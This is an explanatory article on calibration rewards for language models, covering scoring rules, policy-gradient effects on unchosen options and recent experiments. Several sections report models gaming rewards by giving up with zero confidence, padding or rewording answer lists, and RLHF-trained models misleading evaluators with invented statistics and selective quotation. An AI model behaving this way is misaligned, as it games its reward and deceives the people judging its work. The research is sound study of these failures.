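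Their proof also shows that other scoring rules would work as long as, at each honest confidence p, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong answer by no more than the bonus for correctness. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, a third of the questions came with both paragraphs, a third with only one and a third with neither. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems. The comparisons were models trained on correctness alone and a separate classifier trained to judge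 those models' answers.

RLCR nearly eliminated the gap between confidence and accuracy on the kind of question the models were trained on. The table gives results for the same models on six other question sets, and for the maths-trained models on maths.

| Training | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: gap | Maths: accuracy | Maths: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
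| Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Accuracy hardly suffered, as the theorem predicts. But a gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the incentive to be honest doesn't give a model the self-knowledge needed to close it. A small gap can also be luck. On one set of common-sense questions, the model trained on correctness alone looked well calibrated because it claimed 85% to 100% confidence everywhere and happened to get about 90% right.

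The reward reduced the gap more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its gap on the original questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis had a gap of 0.09.

Damani and colleagues also took an already accurate model and trained it with the Brier score alone, without the point for correctness. Its accuracy fell to zero. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which is like recommending that the homeowner polish the casing. The pull towards predictable options therefore does occur in practice, at least when the reward is this simple.

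Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, each with its own confidence, to see how the model rated competing answers. If only one answer can be right, the confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but exceeded 1 on others, so the model was sometimes confident in answers that contradicted each other.

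Researchers still build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same formula and adds confidence statements made during the reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that, in practice, a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to write. If it always writes 90% or more, training never rewards it for writing 30%, even when 30% would have earned a higher reward.

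### Too much weight on calibration

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might multiply the Brier loss by a weight w. An honest model then expects

p − w × p(1 − p)

With w = 3, an honest attempt with a 0.1 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17. The model can instead give up by submitting an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it, which earns zero. Giving up is therefore better than making the honest attempt or recommending A, whose expected reward is −0.25. With this weight, an honest attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above two thirds. In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/w, so when w is 1 or less, any honest attempt with some chance of success is worth making.

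This is because an adviser with weight w and stated confidence q holds 1 − w + 2wq shares. When w is 3, an adviser that states zero confidence holds −2 shares, which is a short position. The position stays short until stated confidence reaches one third, so below that point the adviser gains from failure.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, an even smaller model, on questions with some of the sources removed. With a weight of 2, a model should give up whenever its chance of answering correctly is below one half.

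| Accuracy by difficulty | Correctness only | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

The weight of 2 reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model was giving up when it was unlikely to be right. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. These responses aren't dishonest, but they don't help a decision maker who needs the best available long shot.

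The results varied widely between datasets. On one set of maths problems, the same weight reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On another set, and on the version of the questions with all the sources, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Damani and colleagues saw similar variation with the logarithmic score. Their model gave up almost every time on a toy guessing task but still answered 59.5% of the factual questions correctly. A bad incentive makes this failure possible, but whether it occurs in training seems to depend on the task and the model.

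Tan and colleagues also worked out in general which rewards avoid the problem. One easily checked condition is that, when confidence is almost zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With weight w, the correct answer earns 1 − w and the wrong one earns zero, so w can't exceed 1.

They show that every reward that meets their conditions is a collection of bets, plus flat payments. Each bet is like an exam question where a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so a student should answer only if more than t sure of being right. Buying a share at price t is the same bet on a different scale, since the buyer gains 1 − t or loses t. The same family of rewards thus appears in research on advising firms and on training language models. The developer can choose how much to stake at each level of confidence, which changes whether overconfidence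 or underconfidence is penalized more, but honest reporting remains the model's best strategy.

A weight of exactly 1 only just passes the test, because a correct answer and a wrong answer both earn zero when given with zero confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, suspected that this could make training unstable for agents that search the web. They tried a weight of one third, which puts the correct answer two thirds of a point ahead but weakens the incentive to report confidence honestly. Overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the average reward by 0.04 with a weight of 1, but by only about 0.013 with a weight of one third. They also designed a reward that gives at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. Under their best design, accuracy stayed close to that of agents trained on correctness alone, and calibration error fell by as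 much as 68% in some comparisons.

### Asking only for a recommendation

A decision maker may not need a forecast. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert which option to take and offering the expert a percentage of the realised profit. They also worked out exactly when some reward can make the expert recommend the option the decision maker would prefer.

Each option can be treated as a lottery over outcomes, and the decision maker ranks these lotteries from worst to best. A suitable reward exists if and only if some convex function gives a higher value to one lottery than to another whenever the decision maker strictly prefers it, and also satisfies a technical condition on its slopes. A function is convex if its value for a mixture of two lotteries is never above the average of its values for the two, weighted by their shares of the mixture. A suitable reward exists for anyone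 who maximises expected utility, because the expected utility of a mixture equals that weighted average.

The condition follows from how experts respond to rewards. For any fixed report, the expected reward is linear in the probabilities. For each lottery, the expert picks the report with the highest expected reward, so the reward it expects is the maximum of a set of linear functions, which is always convex. A reward can therefore reproduce only rankings that fit a convex curve.

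Some reasonable preferences can't be expressed as rewards. A landlord with one spare heater and two cold tenants might prefer a coin toss to giving the heater to either tenant outright, because the toss is fair. No reward can make an expert strictly prefer to recommend the toss, since at least one of the two outright choices earns the expert at least as much reward.

If the function is strictly convex, so that its value for a mixture of lotteries is always below the average of its values for those lotteries, the expert also has a strict incentive to forecast the recommended option honestly. The asymmetric rule elicits a probability along with the recommendation because p² is strictly convex. Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit applies again to someone who maximises expected utility over three or more outcomes. They can't use a strictly convex function, because lotteries with the same expected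 utility must get the same number.

### Advisers with a stake in the decision

If the adviser also cares which option the decision maker takes, the reward has to include the compensation Boutilier proposed. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster gets a kickback if the mayor rents the hall.

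Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.4, the mayor rents the hall at 0.5 or above, and the kickback is worth 0.1 on the scale of the Brier score. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.4 loses the forecaster 0.01 in expected score but gains the 0.1 kickback. If the mayor pays the forecaster an extra 0.1 whenever the ceremony stays in the park, the forecaster gets 0.1 either way, so only the Brier score influences the report. In general, the decision maker chooses a proper score as the expert's total reward, subtracts what the expert already gains from the decision, and pays the rest.

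This requires knowing the size of the stake. If the kickback is really worth 0.12, the forecaster still gains 0.02 by getting the mayor to rent the hall. It will lie whenever lying lowers its expected accuracy score by less than 0.02, which happens for beliefs between about 0.36 and 0.5. Boutilier proves general limits on the gain from lying, the size of the lie and the harm to the decision maker when the stake is only roughly known. A decision maker can tighten these limits by penalising misreports more heavily near the thresholds where the decision changes.

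The same subtraction works with the asymmetric rule. An adviser who gains 0.2 from the sale of B's parts would expect 0.2625 if the homeowner tried B, against 0.25 for A, and so would understate A's chance. An extra payment of 0.2 for A removes that incentive. Multiplying the whole reward by ten also works, because the adviser then expects 2.5 from A and 0.825 from B.

A language model's stake could be anything else in its training that favours some recommendations over others, such as raters who like cheap solutions. The developer would have to find and measure that preference before compensating for it.

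### Deciding what counts as a good outcome

The main objection to all these rules is that someone has to specify and measure the decision maker's utility. That is easy when an answer key settles what is correct, but harder even for a boiler repair. Suppose a working boiler is worth $1,000 to the homeowner. Repair A costs $400 and has a 50% chance of working, while repair B costs $40 and has a 25% chance. On average, A is worth $500 − $400 = $100 and B is worth $250 − $40 = $210. An adviser rewarded for success recommends A, even though B is better for the homeowner. Shares that pay out in net dollars would make it recommend B.

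Della Penna describes a case where at least the measurement is easier, because the uncertain event doesn't depend on the advice. The decision maker can then score a recommendation by what it would have been worth, whether or not anyone followed it. For example, once it has rained, anyone can work out the value of having taken an umbrella. The decision maker still has to put a value on each combination of action and weather, and the method doesn't extend to repairs, because their results appear only if somebody tries them.

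Hudson and colleagues encounter the same requirement in their work on how much detail an adviser should give. Their impossibility result concerns scores that must work for any decision rule the decision maker might use. The result might not apply if a developer could write that rule down in full, but people often ask for advice because they don't yet know what their decision should depend on.

When the measured utility leaves something out, the adviser has a strict incentive to ignore it. Suppose repair B sometimes causes a slow leak that the homeowner won't notice for a year, but the developer rewards the adviser after a week. The leak doesn't lower the value of the adviser's shares, so the adviser recommends B as if the leak didn't exist. The homeowner could correct for this if the adviser honestly reported the chance of a leak, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem implies that the reward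 can't give it a strict incentive to do so. The decision maker therefore most needs honest probabilities for the harms that nobody thought to include in the utility, and the reward does nothing to elicit them.

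## What does training on sampled outputs do to beliefs about the outputs not sampled?

The theorems so far describe an adviser that knows how its reports will be rewarded and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Developers instead train a language model by scoring outputs it produces and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The effect on the model's beliefs about alternatives therefore depends on how the model is adjusted as well as on the reward.

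The usual adjustment is a *policy-gradient* step. As Davis and Recht (2025) explain in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, the developer picks a question, samples several answers from the model, turns each answer's score into a weight, and then changes the model's parameters by

weight × slope of log(probability of the sampled answer)

A positive weight makes the sampled answer more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The weight is often the answer's reward minus the average reward, so an answer becomes more likely only if its reward is above average. An answer the model didn't sample gets no weight. Its probability still changes, because the probabilities must add up to one, but that change doesn't reflect whether the answer was right.

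### Three possible faults

Suppose a model diagnoses boiler faults. For one set of symptoms, the fault is in the pressure sensor in 50% of cases, the heat exchanger in 30% and the pump in 20%, and the model's beliefs match these frequencies. In training, it names one part and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It starts by naming each part a third of the time.

The average reward is then 1/3. Naming the sensor earns 0.5 on average, which is 0.17 above that, while naming the heat exchanger earns 0.03 below it and naming the pump 0.13 below. Training therefore makes the model more likely to name the sensor and less likely to name the other two. As it names the sensor more often, the average reward rises towards 0.5, and the rewards for the other parts fall further below the average. The sampling probabilities end at 1, 0 and 0. Always naming the sensor is the best policy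 under this reward, but the model's outputs no longer show that it gives the heat exchanger a higher probability of being at fault than the pump.

Davis and Recht compare several training methods that reward only correctness. The simplest, REINFORCE, maximises the probability of a right answer. GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, also divides the weights by the spread of the rewards, and roughly maximises the arcsine of the square root of that probability. Both methods lead to 1, 0 and 0 here.

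The result is different if the developer keeps drawing answers until some are right and trains only on those, which is a form of rejection sampling. This maximises the logarithm of the probability of a right answer. When each question has a single right answer, this is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the sampling probabilities settle at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But the developer has to test one answer after another on the same question, which is easy with an answer key but not possible with a boiler repair.

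Developers sometimes add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π_ref is the starting model's probability for an option, r the option's expected reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best sampling probabilities are proportional to

π_ref × exp(r/β)

With a uniform starting model and β = 0.1, the three parts get weights of e⁵, e³ and e², or about 148, 20 and 7.4, which give sampling probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The penalty keeps the alternatives' probabilities above zero but distorts them. No value of β would correct this, because the right ratio between the sensor and the heat exchanger requires a β of about 0.39, while the right ratio between the heat exchanger and the pump requires about 0.25. Even a model that started out calibrated, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, would end at about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 with β = 0.1.

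### A reward that restores the beliefs

A small change to the reward gives a very different result. *Narrow Decision Models* discusses an open-source project whose reward is c − p, where c is 1 if the sampled option is right and 0 if it isn't, and p is the model's probability of sampling that option. The training code treats p as a fixed number when it computes the reward.

Suppose the model names the sensor with probability 0.84, the heat exchanger with probability 0.11 and the pump with probability 0.04. The average reward is 0.5 − 0.84 = −0.34 for naming the sensor, 0.19 for the heat exchanger and 0.16 for the pump, so training shifts probability away from the sensor. The shifting stops at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the average reward for every part is zero.

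The general proof is short. The model samples option a with probability p_a and receives c_a − p_a, so the average update is

Σ p_a × (c_a − p_a) × ∇log p_a

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The slope of a logarithm is ∇log p_a = ∇p_a / p_a, so the two factors of p_a cancel:

Σ (c_a − p_a) × ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so the average update follows half the gradient of that score, in the direction that lowers it. On average, this has the same effect as scoring every option, even though the developer sees the outcome of only one at a time. Dividing by p_a makes up for an option being rarely sampled by making the update correspondingly larger each time it is. Inverse-probability weighting uses the same idea.

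This is consistent with Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem, which assumes a decision maker who never picks at random. Here the model samples its choice, so every part has some chance of being named. Consider a second model that gives the sensor the same probability but gives the heat exchanger 0.2 and the pump 0.3. In the theorem's setting, both models' expected reward would be the same for any given report. With sampling, their expected rewards differ because each report sometimes leads to a test of the heat exchanger or the pump.

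That protection fades as a sampling probability approaches zero. Suppose the model names the sensor with probability 0.998 and each of the other parts, including the pump, with probability 0.001. In a standard model, which converts a score for each option into probabilities, the average update to the pump's score is then about sixty times smaller than it was at the uniform start. If the sensor's probability reaches exactly 1, the updates stop. If a developer first trains on correctness alone and later switches to c − p, the model may therefore hardly ever sample the options it needs to learn about.

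The reward also has to enter the update in the right way. If a model could choose its sampling probabilities to maximise its average reward, knowing that they also determine the deduction, it would choose about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27. The c − p reward is thus a rule for updating a model, and would not by itself keep a calculating adviser honest. (Deducting half of p would make 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the best choice for such an adviser.)

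Sampling probabilities also represent beliefs poorly when more than one option could succeed. In the running example, repairs A and B have true success chances of 0.5 and 0.25. Under the c − p reward, their sampling probabilities would settle at 0.625 and 0.375, where both repairs earn −0.125 on average. These probabilities differ by the right amount, but both are too high.

Finally, the developer has to know p. A small classifier computes p directly. A language model that reasons before recommending can reach the same repair through a huge number of different texts, and its probability of recommending that repair is the sum of the probabilities of all those texts. The developer can only estimate this sum by sampling repeatedly.

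### Sampling probabilities in real models

Much of the early evidence comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's whole responses and pick the better one in each pair. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, then uses its scores to reward the first model's responses.

Researchers soon noticed that this training harmed calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites Kadavath et al. (2022) and Tian et al. (2023), who found that RLHF-trained models were worse calibrated than the models they started from. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the starting models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and further training hurt calibration even when it improved accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) mentions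 earlier reports that RLHF had this effect by "collapsing" the distribution of outputs, much as the correctness reward does in the boiler example.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models are calibrated to begin with. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, scores each prediction by the logarithmic rule. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could improve its score by shifting some probability away from those answers. Training would tend to find such a simple improvement, but the model can make this shift only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

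They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pre-trained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Many models with further training were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same model, the pre-trained version and the version trained on example responses were better calibrated than the one trained on preferences between responses.

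Their measure covers only the most common answer. If a model gives that answer 70% of the time and the answer is right 70% of the time, the remaining 30% is the correct total for the alternatives, but the model may divide it badly among them.

Calibration is harder when a model reasons before answering, because it usually can't predict at the start which answer it will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pre-trained models were underconfident on maths when they reasoned first. The most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples were wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports the opposite error. Before reinforcement learning, every model it tested on maths had a gap of more than 0.3 between confidence and accuracy, mostly from overconfidence, and rewarding correctness made the overconfidence worse. Pre-training therefore doesn't reliably produce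 calibrated beliefs on hard problems.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) looked at choices between listed options. They trained three small Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task and measured the probability of the token that states the final choice. The supervised method trained the model directly on the correct option, which amounts to optimizing the logarithmic score. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, gave the following results.

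| Training | Common sense: accuracy | Common sense: gap | Content moderation: accuracy | Content moderation: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.17 | 81.8% | 0.17 |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 0.06 | 88.1% | 0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 83.8% | 0.15 | 88.8% | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning with calibration term | 82.4% | 0.11 | 88.5% | 0.07 |

Reinforcement learning on correctness slightly reduced the gap, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to higher accuracy. The model was still almost certain of nearly every choice, but it was right more often.

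They also found out why there was so little for training to reinforce. They sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, and in about 95% to almost 100% of them the chosen option's token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the choice was right. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes produces, and these models almost never produced a hesitant choice. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to a different option, the model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near certainty, so the final token was merely copying the conclusion of the reasoning.

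A model might conclude A in six samples out of ten and B in the other four, and be almost certain at the end of its reasoning each time. A probability of 0.99 for A at that point therefore doesn't mean that the model gives B a 1% chance. To learn anything about B, a developer has to sample the whole reasoning many times or ask the model for a numerical estimate.

The calibration term in the last row of the table pushes the final token towards equal probabilities for all options whenever the model's choice is wrong. This reduces overconfidence but gives the model no information about which of the other options was better.

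### Stated confidence that nobody rewards

Training on correctness also affects the numbers a model states, even when the reward doesn't depend on them. For one comparison, Damani and colleagues trained a model to reason and answer, rewarded it only for correctness, and asked for its confidence only during testing. The reward didn't depend on that confidence, just as a reward for the chosen option doesn't depend on what the model claims about a rejected one.

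The model became certain of almost all its answers. On the kind of question used in training, its Brier score and calibration gap were both 0.37, as they would be for a model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed 100% confidence. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Before training, the calibration gap was larger, at 0.53, because the model was right only 39.7% of the time. On other kinds of question, the gap grew even though accuracy barely changed.

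*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration under GRPO-style training to weights that depend only on the reward. RLCR addresses this by also scoring the model's stated confidence, but only for the answer it gives.

These experiments measured confidence only in the chosen answer, so they can't show what happened to beliefs about the alternatives. They show that a model's stated confidence can drift a long way when the reward doesn't depend on it. If only one answer can be right, a model that claims 100% confidence in its answer also implies that the alternatives have no chance of being right.

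### When raters reward persuasion

Under RLHF, the reward for a claim about a rejected option depends mostly on how convincing it sounds, because raters usually can't check it.

A slight preference among raters can greatly change how often a model dismisses an alternative. Suppose two responses both recommend repair A and differ only in that one gives B a one-in-four chance and the other gives it almost none. Raters prefer the confident dismissal in 55 of 100 comparisons. A standard reward model, which converts differences in reward into odds of being preferred, then learns a reward difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the original model was equally likely to write either response, training with the earlier penalty at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the dismissal by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model writes it about 88% of the time.

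No experiment has tested exactly this case, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes close. The researchers gave a model a long passage, a question and two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it, so arguing for the wrong answer also meant arguing against the right one. In a second task, models wrote programs. Both tasks had reliable answer keys, which the researchers used to measure correctness but not as the reward in the main experiments.

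For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot responses and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For the programs, they imitated the habits of human testers by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each argument and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

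| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before but approved more outputs, mainly because the wrong ones had become more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem was therefore what the reward failed to detect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

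The trained model's methods would also work against a rejected option. It invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and used arguments with subtle errors of cause and effect. Its arguments were also more consistent than before training, when the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Removing such contradictions makes a response clearer but could also remove honest remarks in favour of the alternative.

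The models had about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the figures can't be carried over to current systems. But the test was in one respect easier than judging advice usually is, because the evaluators could look up the model's claims in the passage or run the program. Someone reading advice often has no way to check a claim such as "cleaning the heat exchanger would probably fail."

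### How models describe options they have just rejected

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 language models share the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. Each model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. The model then explained the neutral traits of both candidates, and GPT-4o rated each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable).

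Every model described the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably on average, while most described the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. The bias grew when the prompt suggested that the model controlled the decision. Some of the models were less biased than the 284 people the researchers also tested.

*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives figures for four models. It also tests a remedy, training the model on 2,500 examples that reward no choice. Many of these examples present the same trait once in a chosen option and once in a rejected one, and base the assessment on the trait itself.

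| Model | Chosen option, before | Rejected option, before | Chosen option, after | Rejected option, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.30 | −3.00 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.76 | −2.54 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.07 | −3.30 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Describing a neutral trait unfavourably is not necessarily false, but both studies also asked models to recall which option had which features, and those answers can be wrong. GPT-4o mini correctly matched 66% of the good features of chosen options but only 34% of those of rejected options, even though all the information was still in the conversation. Larger models generally did better, and the first study found no significant bias in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall.

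Models also seem to treat their own answers differently from answers given by others. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models changed an answer less often when they could see that they had given it. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, seeing it made no significant difference. Models changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

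None of this shows that reinforcement learning causes the bias. The two studies of rejected options tested finished models and didn't compare them with earlier versions. People show the same bias, so a model could have picked it up from human writing during pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B both went through reinforcement learning, yet their scores for chosen and rejected options differed by 5.37 points in one and 0.46 in the other, so other aspects of training must matter a lot.

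There is even less direct evidence on whether models give honest probabilities for the options they reject, because these studies measured tone and recall. A better test would ask a model for each option's chance of success before and after it recommends one, and would repeat this with versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. If the model's estimate for option B fell once it had recommended option A, and fell by more in the later version, that would be evidence that the training had taught it to understate the alternatives' chances.

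## Does scoring every option work when all of them can be checked?

The impossibility theorem assumes that nobody learns how a rejected option would have turned out. A developer with an answer key knows this and can apply an ordinary Brier score to the forecast for every option. Misreporting any forecast then raises the adviser's expected loss. The adviser also gains nothing by steering the decision, because the developer scores the same two forecasts whichever repair the decision maker picks.

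Developers can check a model's answers on exam questions, programming tasks with automatic tests and medical cases with known diagnoses. But a language model usually writes its own answer instead of picking from a list, so developers have to get it to name some alternatives before they can score them.

### Rewarding a list of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to reason once and then write K different answers, each with a stated probability of being correct. The reward is

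number of correct answers − average Brier loss over the K answers

With K = 1, this is the RLCR reward for a single answer. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with K = 3 on three kinds of task. In the first, the model read a patient's symptoms and history and suggested diagnoses, and the answer key could list several correct ones. The second used factual questions with one right answer, but the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. The third consisted of short programming tasks.

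They compared this model with one trained by RLCR on single answers. They either sampled the single-answer model three times or asked it for three answers in one response. The table shows how many of the three answers were correct on average, and how often the top answer was. (The top answer is the first on the list, or a random one of the three separate samples.)

| Model | Diagnosis: correct | Diagnosis: top | Questions: correct | Questions: top | Coding: correct | Coding: top |
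|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for three | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Trained on one, sampled three times | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Trained on one, asked for three | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Trained on three | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.38 | 0.48 |

Models trained to give three answers produced the best lists in every task. Asking the single-answer model for a list gave worse results, especially in diagnosis, and sampling it repeatedly mostly produced the same answers. In a related test with models trained only on correctness, 30 samples from the single-answer model contained about four distinct answers on average, while ten lists from the three-answer model contained about eight.

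In diagnosis, the multi-answer model gave better lists, but its top answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Models trained only on correctness showed a similar drop, from 50% to 42%. A decision maker who acts on the first diagnosis would be worse off with the multi-answer model. The reward doesn't require this drop, since an honest adviser would still give its most likely diagnosis the highest probability. The multi-answer model may do worse because it has to divide its reasoning among the answers. It used about 510 tokens for all three diagnoses, while the single-answer model used about 460 for each.

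### The probabilities for the alternatives

The next table gives the average gap between stated probability and accuracy. Only the two multi-answer models can be compared on the figures for all three answers, because separate samples often repeat an answer.

| Training | Diagnosis: top | Diagnosis: all three | Questions: top | Questions: all three | Coding: top | Coding: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
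| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | – | 0.48 | – | 0.56 | – |
| One answer, with Brier score | 0.02 | – | 0.13 | – | 0.53 | – |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Three answers, with Brier score | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

For the top answer, the multi-answer model matched the single-answer one in diagnosis and beat it in coding, but did much worse on the questions. Across the whole list, the Brier score helped a lot in diagnosis and coding and hardly at all on the questions. The pattern was the same for the chance that the list contained any correct answer, where the gap fell from 0.13 to 0.02 in diagnosis and from 0.44 to 0.26 in coding, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on the questions.

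These averages include the top answer, so they don't isolate the alternatives. But Puri and colleagues also report Brier losses for the top answer and for all three answers together, which is enough to calculate the average loss for the other two. The last row below shows the loss from giving every alternative the same probability, equal to the share of alternatives that were right.

| Brier loss on the second and third answers | Diagnosis | Questions | Coding |
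|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correctness only | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Trained with Brier score | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Same probability for every alternative | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The published figures are rounded, so small differences mean little. Scoring the alternatives didn't measurably improve the forecasts for them in diagnosis, and the trained model didn't beat the constant forecast in any task. The reward gave the model a strict incentive to be honest about every answer on its list, but the resulting forecasts were not very informative.

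On the factual questions, Puri and colleagues traced the problem to the model's tendency to make its three probabilities add up to 1, although the right answer was on the list only 27% of the time. The probabilities were therefore about 0.24 too high on average, which lowered the reward by at least 0.06. Training could in principle have removed this tendency but didn't.

One reason may be that the model seldom tried anything else. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives a formula for how often a nearly honest number appears in training. If one response in a hundred contains such a number, a group of eight responses includes at least one about 8% of the time. Puri and colleagues used 32 responses per question, which raises the chance to about 28%.

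### Padding the list

A reward for the number of correct answers might tempt a model to fill its list with weak or meaningless ones. If the list has a fixed length K and the model states honest probabilities, an answer with probability p adds

p − p(1 − p)/K

to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the best list contains the K most likely answers. With K = 2, an adviser that lists repairs A and B honestly expects about 0.53. If it replaces B with polishing the casing, at a stated probability of zero, it expects only 0.375.

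Averaging does weaken the incentive to be honest. The penalty for reporting 0.05 for B instead of 0.25 falls from 0.04 to 0.02 when K is 2 and to about 0.013 when K is 3.

If the model could choose the length of its list, it could raise its expected reward by adding useless answers. An adviser that lists only A expects a reward of 0.5 minus a Brier loss of 0.25, or 0.25. Adding one useless repair with a stated probability of zero halves the average Brier loss and raises the expected reward to 0.375, and adding a second raises it to about 0.42. Puri and colleagues prevent this by requiring exactly K answers. Subtracting the total Brier loss instead of the average would also work, because an answer with probability p would then add p² to the expected reward, and a useless one would add nothing.

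Rewordings are harder to prevent than exact duplicates. The model gets no reward if two of its answers are identical apart from minor formatting, but it can describe one solution in two ways. Puri and colleagues print three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate results they store. Both count as correct. With K = 2, a second version of A would add 0.375 to the expected reward, while B would add only about 0.16, so if the checker accepts rewordings, the adviser gets more reward for leaving out the real alternative.

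### Making the probabilities add up

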